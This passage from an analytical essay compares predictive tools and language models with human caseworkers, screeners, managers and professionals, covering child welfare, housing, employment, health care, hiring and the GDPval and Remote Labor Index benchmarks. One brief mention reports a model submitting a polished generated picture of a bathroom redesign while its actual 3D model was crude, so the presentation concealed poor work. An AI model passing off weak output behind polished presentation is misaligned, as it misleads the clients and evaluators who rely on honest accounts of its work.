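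With the score, the teams investigated about as many high-scoring children as they did without it, but they became better at picking the ones in trouble. Among children they decided not to investigate, later harm was 0.06 standard deviations lower when they had the score, though this difference is significant only at the 10% level. The drop was especially large for the children in this group with a score of 20, from almost 0.6 standard deviations above average without the tool to about 0.1 with it. Among children the teams did investigate, caseworkers found injuries in about 11% when the teams had the score, compared with 6% when they did not.

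By a rough calculation, this explanation requires investigations to have prevented much more harm with the score than without it. Random assignment made the two groups equally at risk, so if the 70% of children whom teams left alone were safer by 0.06, the other 30% must have been at greater risk by about $0.06 \times 70/30 = 0.14$. For average harm across all children to fall by 0.05, the average investigation must have prevented about $0.05/0.30 = 0.17$ more harm than it did without the score, enough to cancel the extra risk and a little more. That is possible if visits help most where the danger is greatest, and the margins of error also allow for a smaller improvement. The size of the required improvement also suggests that the true benefit may be smaller than the headline figure.

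The trial adds little to the argument about race because only 170 children in it were recorded as Black, and splitting them by score and by access to the tool left as few as 23 in a group. Teams without the score were about 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children with below-average scores than other children with similar scores, while teams that had the score investigated both groups at close to the same rate.

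### How a score can help workers who do not follow it

A child may have a high score because the agency already knows the family well. In the Colorado trial, the agency had investigated 30% of the highest-scoring children within the previous year, and many had open cases. Another investigation might add little, so such a child may have a high $p_0$ (the chance of serious harm without an investigation) but a small $p_0-p_1$ (the reduction an investigation would bring).

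Two families might each have a score of 19. A caseworker visited the first last month and arranged help, and the new report repeats the old complaint. A man with a history of violence has just moved in with the second. Without scores, a team might spend most of its meeting piecing together both histories. With scores, it knows within seconds that both histories are long, and can ask what is new. It then investigates only the second family. The score has helped the team, even though its decisions agree with the score no more than before.

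The teams' written notes fit this account. When a score was available, the notes were 4.1 percentage points more likely to mention other children or custody, and 4.3 points more likely to use words about timing, such as "new" or "prior". The reduction in harm came almost entirely from difficult referrals, including those where the notes expressed uncertainty. Still, the wording of the notes is only indirect evidence of how the teams were thinking. The researchers also cannot rule out that seeing any number on the screen would have reminded teams to consider the family's history. If so, a clear summary of the file might help as much as a prediction, and that is closer to what Allegheny's workers said they wanted.

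Timing may explain why Douglas County's caseworkers benefited less from a similar score. They saw it after forming a view, when it could only confirm or challenge that view. In the larger trial, a team member normally looked up the score after the report was read aloud and before the team deliberated, so it could shape the discussion. The two counties also differed in other ways, and testing this explanation would take a new trial.

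In Colorado, children seem to have come to less harm when workers could see the model's score, even though the model predicted removal and did not use the current allegation. A score that is a poor standard for grading workers can still give them useful information, contrary to critics who think a model with the wrong target must be useless.

In Colorado, harm fell when teams were given the score, though they were free to disregard it and often did. This weakens the argument that the model's accuracy is a reason to limit workers' judgment. Harm fell without any rise in agreement with the score, so agreement is a poor measure of a tool's success. In Allegheny, agreement did rise, but the before-and-after studies tracked services, substantiated reports and removals, none of which shows whether fewer children were hurt.

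The Colorado result may not hold in Allegheny, where screeners individually recommend a decision and a supervisor approves it. The Colorado teams had to agree unanimously. Their trial had no default decisions, and workers faced no professional consequences for ignoring the tool. Allegheny has defaults and reviews of overrides, and some of its screeners were afraid to disagree with the score. To find out whether scores help under Allegheny's conditions, a county would need to run a trial there or in a similar setting and count injuries as well as removals.

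## The same comparison in housing, employment services, health care and hiring

Allegheny County also uses a predictive model to rank homeless people for housing, because it has far fewer places than applicants. In 2019 about 800 long-term units became available, while the county assessed more than 2,000 eligible households. The staff who run the waiting list want the places to go to the people who would be harmed most without a home.

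### Homeless people in Allegheny County

Until August 2020, Allegheny County staff ranked housing applicants with the VI-SPDAT, a questionnaire common across the United States. It could take 45 minutes and included questions about self-harm, drug use and exchanging sex for money. The county replaced it with the Allegheny Housing Assessment (AHA), which draws on county records instead. The Centre for Social Data Analytics' *Using Predictive Risk Modeling to Prioritize Services for People Experiencing Homelessness* (2020) describes how the developers trained three models to predict whether, within a year, a person would have a jail booking, a publicly funded psychiatric inpatient stay, or frequent emergency room visits. They then combined the three results into a score from 1 to 10.

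None of these outcomes is homelessness. The developers had considered future chronic homelessness as an ideal target, but county records cover only contact with shelters and street outreach teams. About 85% of the people who were assessed and got no long-term place did not reappear in the records within a year. The developers dropped the idea, partly because models of chronic homelessness were less accurate than models of the other harms.

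The developers also dropped a fourth model, which predicted contact with drug and alcohol services, even though it was the most accurate, with an AUC of 86%. They dropped it because people with high scores were not clearly more likely to die within the year, and because getting treatment is a good sign as well as a bad one.

The developers compared the AHA with the questionnaire. After updating the model, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services published further figures in *Allegheny Housing Assessment* (2026). The table gives the AUC for each outcome.

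| Outcome within a year | Questionnaire, 2020 test | AHA, 2020 test | Earlier AHA, 2026 report | Updated AHA, 2026 report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychiatric inpatient stay | 59% | 83% | 66% | 71% |
| Jail booking | 57% | 71% | 73% | 72% |
| Frequent emergency visits | 57% | 79% | 68% | 66% |
| Shelter use or street outreach | – | – | 54% | 68% |

The AHA did much better than the questionnaire in 2020, but its developers had fitted it to these outcomes using this county's records, and nobody had done that for the questionnaire. The two reports used different records, so the later drop for psychiatric stays and emergency visits does not necessarily mean the model got worse. Neither report compares the AHA with the staff's judgment.

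Past decisions would not reveal that judgment either. *Algorithm-Assisted Decision Making and Racial Disparities in Housing* (Cheng, Drayton and colleagues, 2024) examined 6,542 assessments of single adults from January 2018 to March 2022. Before the switch to the AHA score, people with high questionnaire scores were more likely to get into a housing programme, and their AHA scores, which the researchers calculated afterwards, made no clear difference. After the switch, the AHA score did make a difference. Strict eligibility rules leave staff little room to move anyone up or down the list, so the records mostly show which score they were using.

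Allegheny County's public web page, *Allegheny Housing Assessment*, describes the tool (AHA) as "far more accurate and equitable" than the questionnaire. Black and white applicants get similar AHA scores, whereas the questionnaire scored white applicants higher. But Cheng, Drayton and colleagues, one of whom led the tool's development, found no evidence that the racial gap in programme admissions had narrowed. Admission rates were 14.5% for Black applicants and 17.6% for white applicants before the AHA, and 19.5% and 23.3% after it.

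### What housing workers objected to

For *Understanding Frontline Workers' and Unhoused Individuals' Perspectives on AI* (2023), Kuo, Jones and colleagues interviewed four county workers, five staff of non-profit services and twelve people who had been homeless. They used comic strips with blank panels to explain each choice the tool's developers had made and to ask participants what they would have done instead. The paper gives the tool a pseudonym, but its predictions and history match the AHA's.

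Several people objected to the targets. Some homeless people go to the emergency room to get out of the cold, so a visit doesn't always mean that someone is ill. A person who used to go every week but goes less often after moving into a tent may be sicker, yet will look healthier in the records. One county worker said that "the lack of engaging in a service is not a lack of need". Another described someone diagnosed with schizophrenia who had stayed in abandoned houses for two years and scored 3 out of 10. A service provider suspected that jail bookings and hospital stays measured costs to powerful institutions more than harm to homeless people.

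Twenty-one interviews cannot show how often the tool ranks people wrongly, and the workers may have been more likely to remember the worst cases. But they object specifically to the targets the tool predicts, so a higher AUC for jail bookings would not resolve their objection.

The Allegheny County Department of Human Services acknowledges that the Allegheny Housing Assessment (AHA) had not been effectively prioritizing the people at highest risk of homelessness. The AHA's AUC for that outcome was 54%, barely better than chance. In August 2025 the county added a fourth model, which predicts shelter use or contact with street outreach, and gave it half the weight. Among people scoring 8 to 10, the share who were homeless again within a year rose from 41% to 56%, while the rates of the other three outcomes hardly changed. The county had therefore been missing an outcome it cared about, and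 could include it while prioritizing people at risk of the other three almost as well as before.

The county's reason for the change is better than any accuracy figure. It cites evidence that its long-term housing programmes effectively eliminate the risk of future homelessness. Let $p_0$ now be the chance that someone is homeless again without a place and $p_1$ the chance with one. If $p_1$ is close to zero, then

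$$p_0 - p_1 \approx p_0,$$

and the people at highest risk are also the ones whose risk a home would reduce most. The county also trained the new models only on people who had not been given housing, so that they would estimate $p_0$. That still assumes that the records capture why some people got places and others didn't. And nobody has shown that housing eliminates jail bookings or emergency visits, which still count towards the score.

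The new target also changed who would get housing. Women's share of single people with the top score fell from 30% to 23%, because men are more often recorded as homeless within a year (38% against 26%). The new target is still a record of service use, and a woman who stays with a violent partner to avoid the street has no shelter record. The county does reserve some places for victims of domestic violence. Some workers would not have chosen this target. One provider thought a young woman newly alone on the street was in more danger than someone who had lived there for years.

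The Allegheny County Department of Human Services promises in its *Allegheny Housing Assessment (AHA) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2026) that staff can always bring up a case for discussion if the score doesn't fit what the person has told them. The workers who spoke to Kuo and colleagues said managers discouraged them from using the alternatives to the score.

Other cities use assessments differently. According to *Toward AI Matching Policies in Homeless Services* (2025), Los Angeles used to rank people by their questionnaire score but now uses the score to decide who is eligible. *The Datafication of Care in Public Homelessness Services* (2025) describes a city that instructs workers in its training material to use assessments to find ways to support people, not to sort them. This use requires no prediction, but a city with too few homes still has to decide who gets one.

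### Families at risk of homelessness in New York

Researchers in New York City compared a model with workers. The workers decided which families should get help to avoid losing their homes, while the model predicted which families would enter a shelter. *Efficient Targeting of Homelessness Prevention Services for Families* followed 11,105 families who applied between October 2004 and June 2008, of whom 12.8% entered a shelter within three years. With the same level of false alarms, the model and a shorter version with only 15 risk factors both identified many more of the families who entered a shelter than the workers had.

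Vanderbilt University (2013) reports that the model would have correctly targeted 26% more of the families who entered a shelter than the workers did, and would have missed almost two-thirds fewer. These figures imply that the workers chose about 72% of the families who later entered a shelter and that the model would have chosen about 91%. The city adopted the model.

This comparison is much fairer than the hotline comparison. The programme exists to prevent shelter entry, so the target is close to its goal. Holding false alarms equal also stops either side from scoring better just by choosing more families. The workers may have passed over families they thought were beyond help, but the researchers found no evidence that any families were too risky to be helped.

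As at the hotline, successful help may have counted against the workers, because a family that got help and stayed housed looks like a false alarm. Suppose the help halved the number of chosen families who entered a shelter. Of every 100 recorded entries, 72 came from families the workers had chosen. Without help, those 72 would have been 144, bringing the total to 172. The workers would then have identified 144 of the 172 families at risk, or 84%. By the same reasoning, the model would have identified between 90% and 95%, depending on how many of its misses were families the workers had helped. Its lead would shrink from 19 points to between 6 and 11.

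### Jobseekers in Germany

In a comparison from German employment offices, the workers were already making the forecast. When someone registers as unemployed, a caseworker meets them, usually for about 50 minutes, and records whether they are likely to find a job within six months.

*Predicting Re-Employment* (van den Berg, Kunaschk and colleagues, 2023) compares these forecasts with two others for the same 1,158 people. One came from the jobseekers, who gave their percentage chance of finding work. The other came from a random forest trained on people who became unemployed in the same five regions a year earlier. None of the three was uniformly better. The jobseekers were very confident, and 48% were certain they would find work. But both they and the caseworkers sometimes knew things that the algorithm's forecasts did not reflect.

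van den Berg and colleagues therefore suggest feeding the human forecasts into the algorithm, or giving the algorithm's predictions to caseworkers. Nothing in the result supports replacing the caseworkers. Denmark, New Zealand and the Belgian region of Flanders have already adopted machine learning for this kind of forecast.

Even here the two sides were not doing quite the same thing. The caseworkers could answer only yes or no, which hides the difference between a 55% chance and a 95% chance. A yes could also mean that the person would find work after some effort to motivate them. Caseworkers also act on their forecasts, so one who correctly sees that someone is at risk and finds them a good training course may make the forecast wrong.

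Caseworkers also have to decide what help to give, and the people at highest risk are not always the ones who would benefit most. A short course might raise the chance of finding work from 40% to 90% for a welder with a lapsed certificate, but only from 15% to 20% for a 62-year-old man with a bad back. The German study is a fair test of who forecasts better, but it does not test who would assign places on the course better.

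### Medical need and medical cost

Many American hospitals run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra nursing and easier appointments. The doctors and nurses involved want to find the patients who need this care most. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations*, studied a widely used commercial model that ranked patients for such a programme by their predicted medical costs.

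Their records covered 43,539 white patients and 6,079 Black patients at one large hospital. The model predicted costs about equally well for both groups. But at the score where the hospital automatically put patients forward for the programme, Black patients had about 4.8 chronic illnesses each, 26.3% more than the 3.8 among white patients. The health system spent roughly $1,800 a year less on a Black patient than on an equally sick white patient, so the model rated Black patients as healthier. Removing the difference in illness at each score would have raised Black patients' share of those put forward from 17.7% to 46.5%.

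When the researchers worked with the manufacturer to change the target from cost to a mixture of health and cost, the bias fell by 84%. Predicting cost more accurately would not have helped, because the costs themselves were unequal.

This study compared Black and white patients with the same score, rather than comparing the model with doctors. It also examined whom doctors enrolled and found that they corrected only a small part of the bias. Workers with discretion will therefore not necessarily make up for a bad target, although these doctors had seen the model's scores, which may have influenced them.

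Cost has another defect as a target. Guerdan and colleagues point out that enrolling someone in a treatment programme can raise their medical costs while improving their health. A hospital that judged its programme by the model's target could then conclude that a successful programme had failed.

### Diagnoses that experts did not treat as truth

A hospital can also misjudge a tool by treating experts' opinions as facts when testing it. In *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?*, Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf (2021) observed managers at a major American hospital evaluating five machine-learning diagnostic tools. Each tool had scored well against labels from qualified experts, but none met the managers' expectations when the hospital tried them out.

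The managers found the explanation largely in the labels. Each label recorded an expert's conclusion, but the experts knew that many such conclusions were uncertain. In their own practice, they dealt with the uncertainty in ways the tools did not reproduce. The managers then used what they had learned to judge the risks and benefits of each tool. Kawakami and colleagues cite the study as evidence that imperfect labels lead to exaggerated claims about workplace AI.

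Wrong labels can reverse a ranking. Suppose 10% of the labels on a set of scans are wrong. A perfect radiologist would agree with only 90% of them. A tool that had learned the labelling experts' habits, including their mistakes, might agree with 95% and appear more accurate. A more powerful tool might reproduce the mistakes more closely.

The study describes how managers at one hospital judged the tools. It gives a reason to distrust high scores against uncertain labels, but it did not compare radiologists with the tools on cases where the correct diagnosis was known, so it does not show that radiologists are more accurate. Researchers can make that comparison where a biopsy or a later scan can settle the diagnosis.

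### Managers who overruled a hiring test

The best evidence against trusting workers' discretion comes from hiring. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) studied 15 firms recruiting for low-skilled service jobs. The firms introduced a test that rated applicants green, yellow or red, but left managers free to hire whom they liked. The main outcome was how long new employees stayed, which matters to employers because they lose what they spent on training when people leave early. After the firms introduced the test, new employees stayed about 15% longer.

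Some managers often overruled the test by hiring yellow applicants when green ones were available, while others rarely did. Among managers with similar applicants, those who overruled it more ended up with people who left sooner. If they had done so because they noticed something useful in interviews, their employees should have stayed at least as long as other managers' did.

Like the bail study's comparison of lenient and strict judges, this one does not depend on what would have happened to the people who were turned away. It does require that the managers were filling similar jobs, because unpleasant night shifts at a site might cause both more overrulings and shorter stays.

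Hoffman, Kahn and Li tested whether managers overruled because they wanted faster workers, even if those workers would leave sooner. If so, frequent overruling should have gone with higher output per hour, which some of the firms recorded. The researchers found no evidence that it did.

An employee's total output is output per hour multiplied by the hours worked before leaving. Someone who stays 10% less time has to produce about 11% more per hour to match the total, since $0.9 \times 1.11 \approx 1$, and more than that to cover the cost of training a replacement. A gain in hourly output too small for the researchers to detect would not have justified a large drop in how long employees stayed.

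This mostly answers the defence. It does not cover the firms that kept no output records, or qualities such as patience with customers and willingness to help colleagues. A manager may also have hired a yellow applicant because the green ones had taken other jobs. But the managers' defenders would have to name a benefit that the managers could see, that the test missed, and that was worth more than the lost service. There are few such benefits in simple jobs where employers mainly want people to stay and work quickly. There would be many more in teaching, so the same two measures would be much weaker evidence about how well a school chooses its teachers.

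Critics of the Allegheny comparison should take this seriously, because the managers, like the hotline screeners, were not explicitly forecasting the outcome the researchers judged them on. The judgment is reasonable because the researchers identified the managers' most likely other aim and measured it. A similar hotline study would test whether fewer children are hurt in cases handled by screeners who often disagree with the model.

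### When the comparison is fair

One way to check a comparison is to ask how a worker who did the job perfectly would score. A hiring manager whose recruits all stayed and worked hard would score very well on length of service. But a New York worker who chose every family at risk and kept them all in their homes would score as if they had found no families at risk.

A mismatch is likely when the target is a record of using a service, such as a hospital bill or an emergency visit, because these records reflect people's access to the service as well as their need for it. It is also likely when workers have to decide whom they can help most, unless the help works so well that risk and benefit are nearly the same. The county argues that this is true of housing and homelessness. Labels that record another expert's opinion cause problems whenever experts are unsure. Developers may make any of these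 problems worse if they choose the target they can predict best.

Comparisons are fairest when workers are asked for the same forecast as the model, in the same form, before they act on it. The German study came close to this. If the workers were making a decision instead, researchers should judge it by an outcome that the employer wants for its own sake, and measure the other things the workers might have been trying to achieve. The comparison is also fairer if the workers and the model choose the same number of people, or raise the same number of false alarms, and if researchers account for what the workers' help prevented.

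## Tests of language models against workers

The AFST can only predict removal, because its developers trained it on removals. A general language model such as ChatGPT has no such fixed target. It learns from a vast amount of text to continue whatever a user writes, so the same model can estimate the chance of a court order, draft a letter to the parents or plan a home visit. Anyone testing it against workers therefore has to decide what counts as doing well. Researchers have recently scored models on whether a forecast came true, whether an expert preferred the model's work to a professional's, and whether a client would have accepted it. Any of these measures can differ from what the workers are trying to achieve, as removal did.

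### ChatGPT and social workers in England

*Making Accurate Judgements in Child Welfare* (Wilkins and Benett, 2025) compared ChatGPT with 581 social workers on 12 anonymised referrals that one English local authority received in 2020. The paper came out online in 2025 and in the May 2026 issue of *Child & Family Social Work*. In one referral, a mental health nurse was worried about an 11-year-old whose uncle used drugs in the family home and seemed to be dealing them there. The child's mother was too frightened of the uncle to ask him to leave.

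The social workers had read the referrals in earlier surveys and estimated the chance, from 0 to 100, of each of several later events. The researchers gave ChatGPT the same referrals and questions and told it to act as an experienced child protection social worker in England. Every referral had one question about what the authority would do in response and another about what kind of official plan, if any, the child would be under within 12 weeks. The lead author wrote three more questions for each referral after reading the case files, which made 60 questions in total.

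| Who mostly determined the answer | Example | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| The authority, sometimes with a court | Will the authority hold a strategy meeting? | 34 |
| The family | Will the mother attend an antenatal appointment? | 9 |
| A social worker and the family together | Will the social worker be able to visit the father at home? | 9 |
| Anyone who might report the family again | Will there be another referral within six months? | 5 |
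| The police or a school | Will the father be arrested? | 3 |

More than half of the questions are about what the authority did. None asks whether a child was hurt.

### The Brier score

Wilkins and Benett graded the answers with the Brier score, a standard measure of error in forecasts. For a single event it is

$$(p-o)^2,$$

where $p$ is the forecast probability and $o$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not, so lower is better. Someone who always answers 0.5 scores 0.25.

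The score gives forecasters a reason to report what they believe. Suppose a social worker thinks there is an 80% chance that a mother will attend an appointment. Reporting 0.8 gives an expected score of $0.8 \times 0.04 + 0.2 \times 0.64 = 0.16$. Exaggerating to 1 gives a worse expected score of 0.20, because the forecast is completely wrong one time in five.

The study used a version that adds up the squared errors for every possible answer and runs from 0 to 2. On a yes-or-no question this doubles the simple score, so always answering 50% gives 0.50. (The paper's worked example has four possible answers with forecasts of 12%, 60%, 2% and 26%, and the second one happens. The paper's formula gives 0.24, but the example lumps the three wrong answers together and arrives at 0.32. If the researchers scored the real answers that way, the absolute scores are unreliable, though both sides would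 have had the same treatment.)

ChatGPT's mean score was 0.42 and the average social worker's was 0.49. Wilkins and Benett report that ChatGPT did better on 11 of the 12 referrals, but that the overall difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.065). The published scores, given to two decimal places, show ChatGPT doing better on ten referrals, worse on one and the same on one. The scores for the tied referral contain an error, because the most accurate worker is listed at 0.40, which is worse than the average worker's 0.34.

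The significance test treated the two sets of scores as unrelated, although both covered the same referrals. Comparing the rounded scores referral by referral gives a p-value just above 0.05. The result is borderline with either method, and 12 referrals from one authority are too few to support a firm conclusion.

Wilkins and Benett used ChatGPT 3.5, which was already old when the paper came out. A current model would probably win more clearly, which raises the question of what a clear win would mean.

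A model that beat the workers' average score would have forecast better than the average individual, which is easier than forecasting better than a team. Suppose two workers give an event probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, and it happens. Their simple Brier scores are 0.01 and 0.25, which average 0.13. Had they pooled their views and said 0.7, they would have scored 0.09. Pooling can help a model too, and Wilkins and Benett say that averaging several answers from ChatGPT would have been a better test of it.

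### Forecasting and deciding what to do

Scoring forecasts is much fairer to workers than scoring hotline decisions on removals, because these workers were at least trying to forecast. But Wilkins and Benett suspect that many of them thought about what they would do with the referral themselves. A worker who believes that a strategy meeting is essential might then answer 90% and lose points because the authority didn't hold one.

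Even a perfect forecast of what an authority will do does not establish what it should do. If an authority rarely manages to visit fathers who live apart from their children, the most accurate forecast for such a visit is a low probability, but a good social worker would still try to see the father.

The events in the study also followed the authority's actual decisions, so, as at the hotline, nobody could check a forecast of what would have happened after a different decision.

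Some of the forecasts would help with decisions. If a pregnant woman is unlikely to attend her appointments, a social worker can ask a midwife to visit her. But the more accurate forecaster might not know that a midwife can visit.

Wilkins and Benett also treat accuracy as only one part of good judgement, citing a review that lists it alongside consistency, benefits to families, professional values and fairness. They point out that when a social worker declares a child to be at risk, other people change what they do, whereas a weather forecast doesn't affect the weather.

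The little evidence available does not clearly support the possible objection that social workers would forecast better about families they knew than about strangers described in a short text. In *Can Child Protection Social Workers Forecast Future Actions, Events and Outcomes?*, two social workers made forecasts about five families they had known for a long time, and having more information did not consistently help them.

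### GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

Other tests ask models to produce a piece of work, which a person then compares with a professional's. For *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI recruited professionals with an average of 14 years' experience to turn their own work into tasks. Each task has a request, often reference files, and a finished product such as a spreadsheet, a legal brief or a nursing care plan. The test covers 44 occupations, which are listed in OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025). They include child, family and school social workers, who account for five of the 220 tasks in the graded set.

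Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) built *Remote Labor Index* mostly from finished projects they bought from freelancers, along with the original instructions and files. One client wanted an engagement ring redesigned with a different cut of stone, and another wanted a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | 1,320 tasks, 220 of them in the graded set | 240 projects |
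| Median time for a professional | 5 hours (graded set) | 11.5 hours |
| Human baseline | One expert's finished product | The finished product of the professional who did the project |
| Judge | An expert in the same occupation, who is not told which product is the AI's | Three evaluators, each taking the view of a "reasonable client" |
| AI succeeds if | The expert rates its work as better or as good | Its work is at least as good and the client would accept it |
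| Best result in the 2025 paper | 47.6% | 2.5% |
| Latest best result | 84.9% | 41.3% |

Models have improved very quickly on both tests. OpenAI reports GDPval scores of 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 83.0% for GPT-5.4 and 80.3% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. These are the most recent such figures, since OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, about a later model, does not include GDPval results. On the Remote Labor Index, the best score had risen to 15.8% by mid-2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. By November it was 41.3%, for the model described in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, which reports 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra.

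GDPval's percentage counts ties as successes, so a model that matched the experts would score above 50% if there were any ties. If 20% of comparisons were ties, for example, it would score 60%. GPT-5.5 scored 84.9%, which is above equality unless about 70% or more of its comparisons were ties. Overall, the graders rated its work on these tasks at least as highly as that of experienced professionals.

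GPT-5.5 nevertheless scored only 6.3% on the Remote Labor Index. Many GDPval tasks involve writing, web research or administration, while the Remote Labor Index has much more design, architecture, animation and audio work. Its projects also take people longer, but the Center for AI Safety found that models were no less likely to succeed on the longer ones. GPT-5.5 therefore matches professionals on most tasks or fails nearly all of them, depending on which tasks are counted.

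### What these tests capture

Both tests are fairer to workers than the hotline comparison. The freelancer who redesigned the ring was trying to satisfy the client, and the evaluators judge the model's ring by the same standard. The evaluators also look at the whole piece of work, whereas scoring by removal within two years gives the same result for a careful assessment of a family and a careless one that happened to end the same way.

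A judge's preference is still a proxy for good work. Experts grading the same GDPval comparison agreed 71% of the time. They partly reward presentation, since GPT-5's win rate rose by 5 percentage points when the researchers told it to check its files and layout more carefully. The researchers concede that graders could sometimes have guessed which work came from an AI, because Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

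Good presentation can also hide bad work. For one architecture project in the Remote Labor Index, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom that it had made with an image generator. Its actual 3D model was crude and misshapen, but evaluators could see this only by opening the file. The Center for AI Safety also tried using an AI judge, which passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators passed 6.3%, so a county that relied on AI to grade AI work could greatly overestimate its quality.

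### Finding the problem, dealing with people and answering for the result

GDPval gives the model a clear request and the files it needs. Patwardhan and colleagues also tried prompts that were on average 42% as long and left out details such as where to find the data. GPT-5 did worse on these because it struggled to work out the context. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as better than earlier models at filling routine gaps and at asking questions when the answer could change the result. Models are therefore getting better at handling incomplete requests, but a high score on the standard tasks is not evidence of this ability.

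A task in this style about the two hungry siblings might include the teacher's account, the family's records and a template, and require a written safety assessment. By then, the screener has already done much of the difficult work. For example, the teacher may have called about unwashed clothes and mentioned that the younger child is afraid to go home only when the screener asked.

GDPval leaves out tasks that depend on communication between individuals, and the Remote Labor Index leaves out projects that involve working with a client or in a team. These exclusions make the tests practical to run, but they remove a large part of social work, so the scores don't measure whether a model would do any of it well.

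The Remote Labor Index also excludes work that evaluators would have to wait to judge, such as raising a website's position in search results. Its evaluators can decide whether a client would accept an advertisement, but not whether the advertisement brought in customers. This gap would be more serious in child protection, where a well-written plan may fail a family. Child protection also has no single reasonable client, since members of the same family can want different things from the county.

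Someone also has to answer for mistakes, and in a win rate, a slightly weaker document and a dangerous one both count as a loss. When experts re-examined the GPT-5 work that had lost to a human's, they rated about 3% of it as catastrophic, a category that included giving a wrong diagnosis or recommending fraud. If the same share of GPT-5.5's losses were catastrophic, that would be about one task in 220. That rate may be acceptable for slide decks but not for decisions about a child's safety. A county would also need the rate for human experts to know whether GPT-5.5's was worse than existing practice.

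Checking the model's work takes time. Experts needed an average of 404 minutes to do a GDPval task and 109 minutes to review a model's attempt. GPT-5 was about 90 times faster than the experts if nobody checked its work, but only 1.12 times faster if an expert reviewed each attempt and redid the ones that fell short. With GPT-5.5's success rate and the same reviewing time, the same formula gives about 2.3 times. Even a model that never failed would be only about 3.6 times faster, because somebody would still spend 109 minutes checking. (The calculation assumes that reviewers notice every failure, and leaves out the time supervisors spend reviewing people's work.)

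An employer can also test models on its own work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, although two had the highest scores on its general index of AI capabilities. An employer's standard can include things an outside grader would miss, but it may also include habits that have little to do with good work.

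### What a fair human baseline needs

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models, sets out what developers should report when they compare a model with people. They should state the number of participants, their qualifications and how the researchers recruited them. They should also report how well the participants did, what resources the participants had, and any differences between the human test and the model's. A developer with no human baseline should explain why one would not be appropriate or feasible.

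*HumanVQA* (2026) includes an audit of 101 reports on tests of models that interpret images. Only 49 had a human baseline, and only one of those mentioned a time limit. Without that information, readers can't tell whether a model beat people who were trying hard or people who were rushing.

Wilkins and Benett disclose most of what *STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends reporting, so readers can see the weaknesses of their baseline. The social workers were volunteers, mostly recruited through social media and emails to a few authorities. Only 11.4% worked in referral and assessment teams, the ones most likely to handle new reports. The workers' individual scores ranged from 0.22 to 1.55, so ChatGPT's 0.42 was far better than some and far worse than others. The extremes may partly reflect luck, since the 581 workers averaged only about 36 judgements each.

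GDPval and the Remote Labor Index each have one human product per task, so neither measures how much professionals differ. In GDPval, the expert who produced the human version usually also wrote the task, and so knew exactly what the request meant. The Remote Labor Index included only projects that a professional had completed successfully, so people automatically score 100%. If a second freelancer with the same instructions would have satisfied the client 80% of the time, the right comparison for Claude Fable 5.2's 41.3% would be 80%, not 100%.

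Researchers should report what the workers were trying to do, as well as their experience, access to records and working conditions. A report on the Allegheny County screeners could describe the last three in full and still mistakenly treat the screeners' decisions as forecasts of removal. Researchers should also tell workers, before they begin, how they will be scored.

A fairer test for a child-abuse hotline would use workers who take such calls every day. The workers and the model would get the same opening report, and both could question an actor playing the caller. Each would then recommend a decision and forecast what would happen with and without a county investigation. Experienced screeners from another county could judge the recommendations without knowing who had made them. Where the screeners disagreed, the researchers should report the disagreement instead of settling it by majority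 vote, because expert opinions about a family can be as uncertain as the diagnostic labels that misled hospital managers.
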